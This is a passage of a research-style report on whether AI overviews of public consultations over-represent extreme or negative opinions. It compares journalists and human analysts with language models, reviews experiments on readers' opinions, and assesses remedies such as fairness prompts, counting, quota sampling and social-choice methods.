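Journalists can also give a small group too much coverage by trying to be fair. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined coverage of global warming in four leading US newspapers from 1988 to 2002. Of 636 randomly sampled news articles, 340 were relevant to whether human activity contributes to warming. In 53 per cent of these, reporters gave roughly equal attention to the view that it does and the view that natural fluctuations alone explain the warming. In another 35 per cent, they presented both sides but emphasised the human contribution, which Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to the science.

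This applies the equal standard to a question on which nearly all experts agree. If 97 per cent of climate scientists accept the human contribution and an article gives the other 3 per cent half its space, that minority's representation ratio is almost 17. The complaint in Amazon's summary of the board game had a ratio above 30, so human reporters and an early AI summariser both gave a rare view a large part of a text.

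At the writing stage, a model does something similar when it uses the pattern "some say, others say" or fills in a template with headings for and against. A reporter who has no objection to quote can phone a sceptic, but a model summarising a fixed set of responses would have to invent an objection to produce the same balance.

Policy opinions also differ from scientific claims. *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that the newspapers had a false balance problem but criticises the study for mixing what the science says with what ought to be done. On what ought to be done, ScienceBlog reports that 78 per cent of articles were "balanced" between courses of action that ranged from cautious to urgent and from voluntary to mandatory. Scientists can establish whether emissions warm the planet, but their agreement does not settle who should pay to reduce them. Giving equal room to both sides of a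 debate about a road charge is therefore not false balance in the same sense, though it may still mislead readers about how many people hold each opinion.

Newspaper coverage has improved since 2002. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*, examined 17 newspapers from five English-speaking countries between 2005 and 2019. Of 2,662 relevant articles, 90 per cent represented the human contribution to climate change accurately and only about 6 per cent gave the two views equal weight. The drop from the 2004 figure of 53 per cent is only a rough measure of improvement, because the later sample included other newspapers as well as editorials and letters. But it is large enough that the 2004 figure no longer describes journalism well, and McAllister and colleagues object to researchers who still cite it as if it did.

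A 2020 study by Wetts found that press releases opposing climate action got about twice as much coverage in three US newspapers as those supporting it. Reporters could therefore describe the science correctly but still favour one side in their choice of material, which an audit of the writing stage alone would miss.

### Vivid cases

Reporters often explain a problem through one person's story. *Effects of exemplification in news reports on the perception of social issues* (1996), by the communication researcher Dolf Zillmann and colleagues, tested how such stories affect readers' estimates of how common the problem is. Participants read different versions of a report about struggling family farms in the United States. One version described only failing farms, while another described failing and successful farms in their true proportions. Readers of the first version estimated less accurately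 how many farms fail, even though the report also gave correct general information. The difference remained one or two weeks later.

*Exaggerated Versus Representative Exemplification in News Reports* (1994) describes a similar experiment with a report on carjacking. Readers who saw stories of people killed during carjackings grossly overestimated how often such killings happen. Only the most extreme set of cases made carjacking seem a more serious national problem, and including precise statistics did not remove that effect. In a 2019 analysis of 26 studies with 5,480 participants, Bigsby and Bigman found that messages with individual cases were more persuasive than messages with statistics or messages without examples.

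The equivalent in a consultation overview is a quotation. Suppose two respondents say the road charge would bankrupt them and 300 say it would cost them a little more. A quotation from one of the two could shape the reader's impression more than the sentence about the 300, even if the overview gives both numbers. The measures that count sentences would not detect this, because they weight vivid and dull sentences equally.

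However, language models do not search for moving stories. In DeliberationBank, the summaries represented unusual opinions slightly less well than common ones, and paraphrasing can turn a bankruptcy into "financial concerns". An AI overview may well tilt less than a newspaper feature in this respect. The advantage disappears if the system quotes the most striking comments verbatim. Losing that detail is also a problem if the bankruptcies are what the council most needs to know about.

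### How people summarise consultations

People who write consultation reports do not necessarily give each view space in proportion to the number of respondents who hold it. In *The nature of public consultation*, Hywel Dda University Health Board in Wales explains that consultations are not votes and that it is important to report concerns and contrary views "robustly" so that decision-makers can take them into account. An analyst who follows this advice might deliberately give a quarter of the report to opponents who make up a tenth of respondents. If a model did the same, opponents would have a representation ratio of 2.5, but the overview would be no more tilted than the analyst's report.

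Officials also don't read every response with the same attention. An account on Wonkhe, a British higher education website, describes senior policy officials reading a chosen set of responses in full to get a sense of the responses overall. The set included eight universities selected as a cross-section of the sector, varying for example in age, league table position and research focus. Choosing different kinds of institution doesn't guarantee a range of opinions, and those officials might learn of a rare objection from a university outside the set only through a colleague's summary.

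The set also shows how organisations can get more attention than individuals. Aaronson and Moreno argue that officials working on AI policy tend to lean on academics and business leaders, who often have a direct interest in the rules. They found little sign that officials in Australia, Colombia or the United States had responded to what the public told them. A long submission from a trade association may deserve more room than a one-line comment because it contains more evidence. But organisations tend to write in measured language, so giving them more attention probably reduces the share of angry opinion in a human report, whatever its effect on the balance between supporters and opponents.

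The way analysts report campaign responses can change an overview more than almost any wording error a language model could make. Transport Scotland's *Who Responded to the Consultation?* lists 67 responses, 42 of them from organisations, plus 1,107 emails from a campaign. If analysts had counted everything together, the campaign would have made up 94 per cent of the total, but if they reported it separately, it could take up a single paragraph.

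Human analysts have handled campaign responses inconsistently. The Consultation Institute warns that deleting campaign letters breaches the duty to consider all responses, while treating 1,000 copies as independent viewpoints distorts the evidence. It recommends counting every submission, combining identical content and documenting the method in advance. The EU Ombudsman criticised the European Commission for not reporting campaign submissions at all. In a British dispute over lobbying reforms, the group Unlock Democracy co-ordinated 1,300 responses through its website, but the government's analysis identified only 79 individuals, according to The Independent. Campaigners accused the government of leaving out more than a thousand people.

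An AI pipeline can at least apply one rule to every campaign. Without a rule, the outcome depends on the pipeline's design. A model that processes all 1,107 emails repeatedly encounters the same argument and may present it as the main view. Software that removes duplicates may leave a single copy, and the original number is then lost unless the system recorded it. Either outcome can occur even if the model does not favour negative opinions.

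Words such as "many" are a problem in human reports too. The Department for Transport prefers phrases to exact percentages, which leaves writers free to call 15 per cent "many" in one paragraph and "some" in the next. It is unclear whether human analysts use that freedom more than models do, or more often for objections than for praise.

### People and models on the same sources

A direct comparison requires people and models to summarise the same texts. Zhang and colleagues made such a comparison in 2023, using human-written and GPT-3.5 Turbo summaries of Amazon and Yelp reviews, with eight reviews per summary. They grouped Amazon reviews by star rating and Yelp reviews as positive, neutral or negative. They estimated each group's share of the summary using word matching, BERTScore, and BARTScore, which assesses the summary as a whole.

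In the table, "unfair summaries" is the Binary Unfair Rate in per cent, calculated with its 80 per cent threshold, and "shortfall" is the Unfair Error Rate in percentage points.

| Reviews and method | Unfair summaries: people | Unfair summaries: model | Shortfall: people | Shortfall: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, matching words | 95.0 | 68.3 | 18.5 | 4.0 |
| Amazon, BERTScore | 95.0 | 76.7 | 18.5 | 6.0 |
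| Amazon, BARTScore | 91.7 | 93.3 | 9.4 | 9.5 |
| Yelp, matching words | 68.0 | 21.0 | 26.4 | 3.1 |
| Yelp, BERTScore | 53.0 | 36.0 | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| Yelp, BARTScore | 56.0 | 64.0 | 10.1 | 6.3 |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the human summaries were even less fair than the model's. Most of the figures support this, but the largest differences look doubtful. If all five star ratings enter the formula, the average shortfall can't exceed 20 points, and it reaches 20 only when a summary contains nothing from the groups that wrote the reviews. The 18.5 reported for human summaries is therefore hard to believe. Word matching may have missed points that people put in their own words, but that wouldn't explain why the BERTScore row has exactly the same two human figures, which could be a copying error.

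BARTScore is the most credible of the three methods because its estimates correlated at about 0.91 with human judgements on a set of tweets, after the researchers tuned one setting. By this measure, people and the model scored about the same on Amazon reviews. On Yelp reviews, people produced unfair summaries less often, but their average shortfall was larger.

The test was also very strict for short texts. If one of eight reviewers gave three stars, three-star reviews made up about 12.5 per cent of the source text, and the summary had to give them at least 10 per cent of its content. A person writing five sentences could easily leave them out. The human summaries came from an existing dataset for teaching models to summarise, so their writers probably had no instructions to preserve each rating's share. An experienced consultation analyst might do better.

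In 2024 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the country's corporate regulator, ran a trial closer to government work. Its staff and Llama 2 70B summarised the same submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. In a blind assessment, the staff's summaries scored 81 per cent of the available points and the model's scored 47 per cent. The assessors looked for things like recommendations and references to the regulator, so a summary could score well and still misstate the balance of opinion. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are also far behind the models of late 2026, so these results are not a guide to current tools.

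More recent comparisons cover narrower tasks. The UK tests compared how people and tools assigned themes, not how they wrote overviews. *Citing Less Critically* found that models were milder than human authors in some sections of a paper and harsher in others.

None of these comparisons measures whether people or models give more space to extreme opinions. Researchers could test this simply with the Amazon reviews by checking whether one-star and five-star reviews gained space at the expense of three-star ones, separately for the human and the model summaries. For policy, they would need consultation analysts and current models to summarise the same responses at the same length and with the same instructions. If the instructions differed, a human report written to bring out contrary views would seem more negative than an AI overview written to find common themes, even if analysts and models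 would produce similar summaries under the same instructions.

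## Whether a tilted overview changes what readers think

A tilted overview can mislead readers about what other people think without changing their own opinion. Someone who supports a city's road charge might read an overview that exaggerates the opposition, conclude that the city is divided, and still support the charge. Most experiments have measured the reader's own opinion, which tends to move slightly towards whatever the summary emphasises. Researchers have paid less attention to what readers believe others think, which matters more to an official who wants to know how much resistance to expect.

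### One-sided summaries above search results

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed, in random order, four results describing benefits, four describing harms and four that were neutral. About four fifths of participants also saw a 100-word "AI Overview" of the results, either at the top of the page or halfway down. GPT-4o had written it under instructions to emphasise either the benefits or the harms.

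Everything in the summary was also in the results, and participants spent about as long on the page with it as without it. Any effect must therefore have come from what the summary emphasised or repeated. A third of the results were about harms, but a harm summary was entirely about them, giving harms a representation ratio of 3.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with an asterisk where the difference was statistically significant. A positive number means a higher score.

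| Outcome | Benefit summary or none | Harm summary or none | Benefit summary at top or middle | Harm summary at top or middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.25* | -0.27* | 0.10 | -0.17* |
| Intention to use it | 0.09 | -0.21* | 0.08 | -0.11 |
| Policy support | 0.04 | -0.23* | -0.02 | -0.07 |

On the six-point attitude scale, people who saw no summary averaged 3.43, readers of benefit summaries 3.81 and readers of harm summaries 3.05. If attitudes follow a bell curve, about 61 per cent of people who saw no summary had a more favourable attitude than the average reader of a harm summary. The shift is modest, but it came from one short text shown on the same page as balanced results.

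Xu and colleagues conclude that summaries also moved policy support towards the stance each summary took. However, only the harm summaries had a clear effect, and its direction is hard to interpret. Participants rated their support for a restriction, such as limits on the sale of raw milk. A warning about harm should have raised their scores, but the published scores fell. The researchers may have reversed the scale before the analysis, but the paper doesn't explain the scoring.

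The table gives only weak evidence that negative summaries persuade more than positive ones. Even on policy support, where the gap was widest, a difference this large would occur about once in ten experiments if both kinds of summary were equally persuasive. Readers rated harm summaries as more useful than benefit summaries, but not as more trustworthy. A summariser trained on usefulness ratings could therefore learn to emphasise objections.

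Policy overviews are rarely as one-sided as these summaries. The overview in the worked example of 1,000 responses raised the share of negative opinion by 15 percentage points, while the summaries in the experiment raised the share of harms by 67 points. If the effect on attitudes is proportional to the tilt, the overview in the worked example would shift attitudes by about 0.06 standard deviations. An experiment would need more than 4,000 people in each group to detect that reliably. Nobody has tested whether the effect is proportional, and the experiment had no balanced summary to compare with the tilted ones.

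The summaries also described evidence about health, whereas a policy overview reports people's opinions. A reader who believes that "raw milk consumption poses significant health risks" has a reason to avoid raw milk, but a reader can believe that "some residents fear that the charge will close shops" without sharing the fear. The harm summary on genetically modified food did attribute its warnings to people's fears and concerns, but the main analysis combined all four topics, so it can't show whether that wording was less persuasive.

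Product reviews are closer to a policy overview because they are opinions. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes research at the University of California, San Diego, in which people were more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary of its reviews than after reading one by a human. Summaries of other people's opinions can evidently affect a choice, at least when readers are shoppers with no stake in the dispute.

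### Tilts that nobody requested

In the search experiment, GPT-4o was instructed to produce the tilt. An official who asks for a neutral overview would get only whatever tilt the model adds by default. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this default tilt in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. Their 1,912 participants read about the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments in the United States. Each person read either Wikipedia's summaries or GPT-4o's. Some of GPT-4o's summaries had no requested slant, while others were deliberately liberal or conservative. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

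| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, no requested slant | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | -0.13 |

The default summaries moved opinion half as far as the deliberately liberal ones. But when Shu and colleagues estimated the default effect separately for liberal, moderate and conservative readers, it was not significant for any group. The experiment also compared the default summaries with Wikipedia's rather than with a neutral standard, so part of the difference could come from a tilt in Wikipedia's summaries. The result supports the view that a model's default political lean can influence readers' opinions, but the experiment did not test whether a lean towards negative or extreme opinions would do the same.

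Readers may also trust a text that has lost some of its content. In their experiments on chains of AI retellings, Ghafouri and Ferrara showed people either the original texts or versions that had been retold 100 times. Readers found the retold versions more credible and polished but less balanced, and they recalled the facts less well. These findings come from several experiments with different texts, so they don't show whether readers who noticed a missing viewpoint still trusted the text that omitted it.

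### Percentages and written summaries

An accurate summary can still influence readers by showing them what most people think. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, had 144 people read simulated online discussions of political topics. They tested two kinds of AI summary: a percentage breakdown of how many commenters agreed or disagreed, and a written account of the discussion. The percentages drew readers towards the majority view more strongly than the comments alone did. The written summaries made polarised threads seem more balanced than they were, so readers changed their opinions less.

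According to CHI 2026 map's *Narratives and Perspectives*, a review of the experiment, GPT-4.5 wrote the six threads, in which users argued strongly for or against a topic in either a civil or a toxic tone. Participants had a fixed time to read. Neither kind of summary significantly affected how willing they were to join the discussion, but the tone of the thread did. The sample was small, and real discussions rarely consist only of people with firm opinions, so the experiment needs repeating with real responses.

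Writing "some say, others say" would create this kind of false balance. Reporting how many people hold each view is the obvious remedy, but the same experiment suggests that seeing those numbers moves readers towards the majority view.

Whether that push is a problem depends on what the overview is for. A council estimating how many objections to expect needs the number, but a citizen deciding how to vote on the charge may do better to weigh the arguments before learning which side is larger. Following the majority can be reasonable, since widespread dislike of a plan among one's neighbours is some evidence that it has faults. It is a mistake when the percentage describes an unrepresentative group. In the earlier example of a self-selected consultation, an accurate report that 56 per cent of respondents opposed the charge could pull readers towards a position that most of the city rejects.

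How much an overview changes readers' opinions is therefore a poor measure of how badly it distorts the sources. In this experiment, the percentages changed readers' opinions more than the written summaries did, although the summaries misrepresented the discussion more. Researchers could measure distortion better by asking readers what share of people hold each opinion and comparing their answers with the true shares.

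### Comments that come to resemble the summary

Overviews may also influence what people write next. Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026), in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, ran two preregistered experiments in simulated social media environments. AI summaries improved the quality of participants' comments and did not systematically make the comments more toxic or negative. But people who saw summaries engaged less with the threads, and their comments were closer in meaning to the summary.

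This similarity doesn't necessarily mean agreement. Software that compares meanings would probably score "The charge will ruin local shops" and "The charge won't ruin local shops" as similar because they are about the same thing. Heseltine and colleagues describe the summaries as informational anchors that shape the discussion. A summary may therefore influence which arguments people discuss more than which side they take.

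If an overview is published partway through a consultation, its omissions could carry over into later responses. Suppose a council's interim overview of responses to a proposed charge mentions the cost to drivers but not the patients who would pay it on every trip to hospital. Later respondents, both for and against, might then write mostly about drivers. Even if the final overview represented all the responses accurately, it could still under-represent the patients.

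Evidence from shopping sites is mixed. *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content* cites two field studies of how customer reviews changed after AI summaries appeared. Alavi and Nozari (2025) found that later reviews covered a narrower range of topics, which they attributed to anchoring. Su and colleagues (2024) found that reviews became richer in content, and suggested that customers took more care once they saw that their reviews could influence a summary. Both effects could occur together in a consultation if people wrote longer responses about fewer subjects.

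### Readers who can ignore the summary

These experiments showed people the summary directly, whereas the Weibo study, which found no significant effect on later posts, examined a folded summary that users had to open. The results are compatible because the average effect on a group depends on how many of its members read the summary. In the search experiment, about three quarters of the people given a harm summary said they had noticed and read it. If the summary had no effect on the rest, the average shift of 0.27 standard deviations implies a shift of about 0.35 among those who read it. If only 5 per cent of a platform's users opened an equally persuasive summary, the average would shift by less than 0.02 standard deviations, which a study of the whole platform could easily miss.

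The studies also measured different outcomes. The search experiment recorded attitudes minutes after people read the summary, while the Weibo study tracked the sentiment of posts over several days. Someone whose opinion shifts slightly may never post about it, and those who do post may have held firm opinions before any summary appeared. The experiments do not show how long the effects last.

*An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026) reports that people viewing search pages engaged significantly more with AI-generated content than with ordinary links. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that about 18 per cent of the Google searches in its data produced an AI Overview. Users clicked a search result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with an overview and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one, and they very rarely clicked the sources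 the overview cited.

These click rates come from ordinary browsing, so they don't prove that the overviews reduced clicking, since Google may show overviews more often for questions that a few sentences can answer. Either way, most people who see an overview never open an article that might correct it. Opening one might not help much, because the tilted summaries in the search experiment changed attitudes even with opposing headlines on the same page.

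Trust also affects how much a summary influences readers. Benefit summaries significantly changed attitudes only among participants who rated their general trust in AI above about 3.4 out of 6. In a Pew Research Center survey, 46 per cent of Americans who had seen AI summaries in search results had little or no trust in them, and 6 per cent trusted them a lot. Readers might trust an overview on a government website more because officials have approved it, or less if they suspect the government wants a particular answer.

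### Officials

No published experiment appears to have had officials make a policy decision after reading a tilted overview. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) comes closer than the other experiments because its texts summarised what residents had told civic decision-makers, but its readers were members of the public. It reports that how an AI-written narrative was composed changed readers' respect for and trust in the people it described by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale. Concrete narratives supported respect and trust even when readers held a different view. If officials react similarly, an overview that reduces a dialysis patient's account to "accessibility concerns" may weaken officials' respect for the patient as well as hide the reason for the objection.

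Officials usually know more about a policy than the public does, which may protect them from some tilted overviews. In the search experiment, benefit summaries had less influence on the attitudes of people who said they knew the topic well, but familiarity did not significantly change the influence of harm summaries. Expertise might therefore protect officials more against overviews that hide criticism than against those that exaggerate it. However, participants rated their familiarity only after seeing the page, and results from consumers who know about raw milk are weak evidence about civil servants.

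An overview could also change an official's decision without changing the official's opinion of the policy. A minister who favours the road charge might postpone it after reading an overview that makes a tenth of respondents look like a third. A questionnaire about the minister's attitude to the charge would not detect this effect. Researchers would have to give officials faithful and tilted overviews of the same responses, then ask how much opposition they expect and whether they would proceed, amend the plan or drop it.

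## Whether instructions, sampling and counts can correct the tilt

An official who suspects that overviews are tilted can change the model's instructions, the texts it reads, the way the system combines opinions, or the information shown alongside the overview. The results can also help identify the cause. If new instructions alone bring overviews closer to their sources, at least part of the tilt probably arose at the writing stage. But a remedy at one stage may offset an error from another. If mostly hardliners had answered a consultation, a prompt that favoured moderates would improve the overview even if the model had already summarised the responses accurately.

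### Instructions to be fair

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy. Huang and colleagues tested four prompts on FairNews, where summaries had seemed to lose most of their centrist content. One told the model to separate facts from opinions and represent perspectives in a balanced way, and another told it to act as an unbiased assistant. A third, structured prompt told it to identify the different sides, summarise one-sided articles in proportion while noting that other views exist, and add no opinions. The most detailed prompt included each publisher's name and political leaning, and told the model to keep each article's emphasis and sentiment.

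The structured prompt gave the most consistent results across the three model families but increased neutral tone the least. The prompt with the publishers' leanings increased it the most but also reduced quality the most. Scores for the balance of left, centre and right improved in some cases and worsened in others. The wording of a prompt therefore affects the tilt, which suggests that some of it arises at the writing stage, but no prompt reliably removed it. The balance scores don't record which group gained, so it is unclear whether the missing centre returned. A more neutral tone is also an improvement only if the sources are neutral. If residents are furious about a road charge, a neutral overview softens their criticism.

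The published quality scores need checking. One of them measures how many words a summary shares with its sources. With the most detailed prompt, this score fell by exactly 0.038 for at least seven Llama and Qwen models in all four article orders. Models generate text partly at random, so separate runs should almost never produce 28 identical differences.

None of the four prompts had much effect on sentiment towards the people and organisations in the articles. Huang and colleagues suspect that models encode this sentiment too deeply for a prompt to change. The measure may be another reason. When a text calmly reports that someone criticised a decision, the measure can score it as negative towards the critic, and an instruction to be fair would not change that score.

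After debiasing, summaries in all three families also mentioned fewer of the names in the articles. The drop was small, but the original summaries had kept only 7 to 10 per cent of the names. A similar loss in a consultation summary could replace "the kidney patients' association" with "some groups", making an objection harder to trace.

Huang and colleagues also tried choosing among finished summaries. The largest model in each family compared the family's summaries in pairs and picked the fairest by majority vote. Llama's selected summaries gave the sides more equal room but otherwise scored about the same, Qwen's scores hardly changed, and Gemma's improved on proportionality but got worse on most other measures. They told the judging model to look for both equal and proportional representation, which is impossible when the sources don't represent the sides equally. Selection also can't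 restore an opinion that every candidate summary left out.

### Asking the model to count

A prompt can ask for numbers instead of fairness in general. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) told models to work out how many texts out of the total took each side, then write a summary that reflected those frequencies. The idea comes from research showing that people reason better about "10 out of 100" than about abstract probabilities.

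They tested five models on 900 sets of eight product reviews and 900 sets of 30 political tweets. A third of the sets were split equally between two sides, and in the rest one side had 75 per cent of the texts. The table shows how adding counting to the prompt changed the average shortfall, in percentage points. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Model | Reviews: counting only | Reviews: counting and step-by-step reasoning | Tweets: counting only | Tweets: counting and step-by-step reasoning |
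|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +0.17 | -0.14 | +0.12 | -0.21 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.05 | -0.38 | +0.26 | -0.14 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | -0.21 | +0.12 | -0.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.66 | +0.22 | +0.25 | -0.27 |
| Llama 3 70B | +0.07 | -0.25 | -0.01 | -0.51 |

Counting alone usually made the summaries slightly less fair. Adding an instruction to think step by step made them fairer in nine of the ten comparisons, but only by a little. The largest gain reduced the shortfall from 8.87 to 8.36 points. In one example, Llama 3 8B skipped the counting and went straight to its assessment of the product. Results were mixed for a more elaborate version, in which separate copies of a model summarised, counted, judged and edited.

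The scores before the intervention are more informative than the changes. On tweets, about two thirds of summaries gave one side less than 80 per cent of its share, and the average shortfall was between 8.4 and 8.9 points. The scores would be almost the same if every summary gave each side half the text. The evenly split sets would pass, and the other two thirds, split 75 to 25, would fail. In each failure, the larger side would fall 25 points short and the smaller side would have no shortfall, so the average would be 12.5 points for the two sides, or 8.3 over all the sets. If the measure is right, the smaller side had a representation ratio of about 2 in the uneven sets, whatever its opinions were. But a measure that barely distinguishes 75 per cent from 50 would produce the same scores.

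Giving the models the true counts worked best, which suggests that part of the tilt comes from missing or wrong counts. Software can supply the correct ones, but in a consultation someone would first have to label every response, and any errors in the labels would carry over into the overview. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may count better.

### Choosing what the model reads

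Designers can also correct how texts are selected. Marozzo and Iannicelli (2026), in *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization*, had software label each text by sentiment, emotion and topic. They calculated each label's share of the whole collection and set matching quotas for a small sample. In the simplest version, the software went through the texts in order of relevance and skipped any that would exceed a quota. GPT-5 then summarised the sample.

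In a test on product reviews, hotel reviews and posts about the 2024 US election, the three versions of the method scored 0.65 to 0.68 for topic coverage with 20 texts per sample, compared with 0.57 for random samples. Samples chosen by quotas for sentiment alone scored 0.56, so a sample can have the right mix of positive and negative texts and still miss many of the reasons behind them.

The summaries of these samples were also closer to GPT-5's summary of the full collection, with a similarity of 0.85 to 0.87, compared with 0.77 for random samples. But that comparison treats the full summary as correct. If GPT-5 softened criticism when it read everything, a sample summary with the same softening would still score well. The result shows that quotas reduce selection errors, but not how much tilt the writing stage adds.

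Quotas can exclude rare opinions. In a sample of 20, the quota for a topic that makes up 2 per cent of the collection is 0.4 texts, which the simplest version rounds down to zero. A random sample would include that topic about a third of the time. The relevance score adds to the problem by favouring texts that use the most common topic words.

Marozzo and Iannicelli call their samples balanced because they keep the collection's own proportions. A designer might instead take equal numbers from each side, which can over-represent the smaller side. Suppose 900 people support a road charge and 100 oppose it. If the model reads 50 responses from each side and summarises them faithfully, opponents get half the overview, which is a representation ratio of 5 under the proportional standard. Equal samples are still useful for learning why a small group objects, but the model and the reader need to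 know the original numbers.

### Letting participants' votes choose

On some online platforms, participants vote on each other's opinions, and software uses the votes to decide which opinions to show. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares several selection rules using discussions about protest on one such platform, Remesh. An engagement rule picks the opinions with the most approvals. A bridging rule scores each opinion by its lowest approval rate in any political group and picks those with the highest scores. A diversity rule picks opinions that cover as much of the range of views as possible.

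Other rules aim for justified representation, a standard from the theory of voting. If a rule selects five opinions to represent 300 people, each opinion corresponds to 60 people. Whenever at least 60 people approve of the same opinion, the selection must include an opinion that at least one of them approves of. A stricter version also divides participants evenly among the selected opinions.

On controversial questions, the engagement rule left about as many people as random selection did, or more, without any selected opinion they approved of. Bridging did better, and the rules based on justified representation usually did best when there was room for only a few opinions. No rule was best on every criterion. A bridging rule is a poor choice for an overview of disagreement because it gives low scores to opinions that one side loves and the other rejects, so it would leave out many extreme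 opinions.

Remesh and a similar platform, Polis, have used bridging in real public discussions, but Hafid and colleagues made their comparison afterwards, on stored data. Each participant on these platforms rates only a small fraction of the statements (*The New Mathematics of Democracy*, 2026), so the Remesh data include estimated votes. The findings held on a second dataset without estimated votes, from a virtual UK citizens' assembly. The guarantee of justified representation doesn't protect very small groups. When five opinions are selected, it covers only groups that make up at least 20 per cent of respondents. If dialysis patients made up 1 per cent, the selection would need 100 opinions to cover them.

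Showing participants' own statements avoids rewording them and doesn't necessarily make the selection worse. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), two voting rules that chose existing statements did slightly better on a measure of common ground than methods that had a model write new ones.

### Combining opinions before writing

A system can also select the opinions for an overview before a model writes any of it. Aghaebe and colleagues did this with film reviews. They first reduced each review to positive or negative opinions on aspects such as plot and pacing. Software then looked for the set of opinions that disagreed least with all the reviews together, and averaged any sets that tied. A model turned each resulting opinion into a short statement, and then combined the statements into a paragraph.

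They compared this with giving the model all the reviews and asking it to combine them itself. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 1 to 10 for how clearly they showed disagreement ("contrast") and how accurately they showed how common each opinion was ("prevalence").

| Model | Contrast: model combines | Contrast: software combines | Prevalence: model combines | Prevalence: software combines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
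| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 | 1.31 | 6.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 | 3.52 | 6.96 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.68 | 6.63 | 6.87 | 6.80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.36 | 6.71 | 6.67 | 6.93 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 | 6.83 | 6.23 |

The two Llama models improved a lot, so their main difficulty was combining conflicting reviews rather than writing about them. GPT-5 got worse on both measures, although it became better at preserving whether the reviews' opinions were positive or negative. A ministry using a strong current model may therefore gain nothing from this method.

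The merging rule can itself hide a minority opinion. Suppose 60 reviewers dislike a plot and 40 like it. Calling the plot bad contradicts 40 reviews and calling it good contradicts 60, so a rule that picks the label contradicting the fewest reviews will produce "bad". Unless the system also passes on the 60-40 split or a "mixed" label, the model's input won't show that anyone liked the plot. Opinions about a policy also need more than two labels, since "scrap the charge" and "delay the charge" would otherwise both count as negative.

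### A set of statements instead of one overview

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (*Generative Social Choice*, 2023) replaced the single overview with several statements, each meant to represent an equal share of participants. They surveyed 100 US residents about abortion policy. A model predicted how highly each person would rate any statement, and wrote candidate statements for clusters of like-minded people. The system found each candidate's 20th-highest predicted rating and chose the candidate for which that rating was highest. It then set aside the 20 people that statement suited best and repeated the process with the rest until it had five statements.

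If the model's predictions and candidates were perfect, this procedure would guarantee a strong form of representation, in which no group of 20 or more people would all rate the same alternative statement at or above some level of approval while rating their assigned statements below it. The format also helps readers, because each statement stands for a fifth of the participants. An extreme position that a fifth of participants hold gets one statement, however forcefully they express it.

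To test the statements, the researchers asked 100 new people to rate them, then assigned 20 people to each statement so that the ratings were as high as possible. Of the 100, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When GPT-4o read all the responses and wrote five statements in one go, the figure was 78. The difference could be due to chance, so asking for several distinct statements may matter more than the elaborate procedure.

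The guarantee depends on how well the model predicts people's ratings. In Fish and colleagues' tests, the predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that models predict participants' preferences poorly, especially on contested topics, where this method would be most useful. A follow-up by Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), found that its sets of statements often included several covering similar opinions. A reader who counted the statements without checking how many people each represented could overestimate how common those opinions were.

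### Counts and links

Printing a count beside each claim can stop readers from assuming that the views given the most space have the most support, though it doesn't make the overview proportional. An official can then give the dialysis patients' objection extra space without making it look common. The official should also state whether each figure covers everyone who responded or only those who answered the relevant question, and report campaign responses separately.

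Software should insert these figures from the labelled responses, because models tend to lose percentages when they rewrite a text several times. Any labelling errors will carry over into the figures, and printing a number makes them look precise. Even accurate percentages can draw readers towards the majority view. In real consultations, the UK's water review published counts for themes, while Canada's ministry left such figures out of its summary.

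Links from each claim to the original responses let readers check the wording and strength of an opinion. The dashboard that researchers built for responses to the EU's Digital Fairness Act consultation links quotations in this way. But these links show only that someone expressed the opinion. To reveal what the overview left out, the system also needs links from every response to the claims that cover it. If 140 of 1,000 responses weren't linked to any claim, an official could read those 140 to look for a missing objection.

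Before publishing responses, officials must obtain permission or remove personal and commercial information. Most readers will probably never follow the links, but a few determined critics who do may be enough, as in Canada.

### Review by the people who responded

Fish and colleagues propose a vote as a safeguard for important decisions. Participants would vote on the system's statements alongside statements written by other participants. Organisers would adopt the system's set only if the vote revealed no sufficiently large group that the set had left out. Otherwise, they could run the process again or choose a set that passed the test. The researchers' abortion survey did not include this step, since different people supplied the opinions and rated the statements.

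Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues have tried a different kind of review. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes how their participants repeatedly criticise and vote on complete statements drafted by a model. According to Fish and colleagues, participants preferred the resulting statements to those of human mediators. But the process aims for a statement that everyone can accept, so it rewards leaving out whatever people still disagree about.

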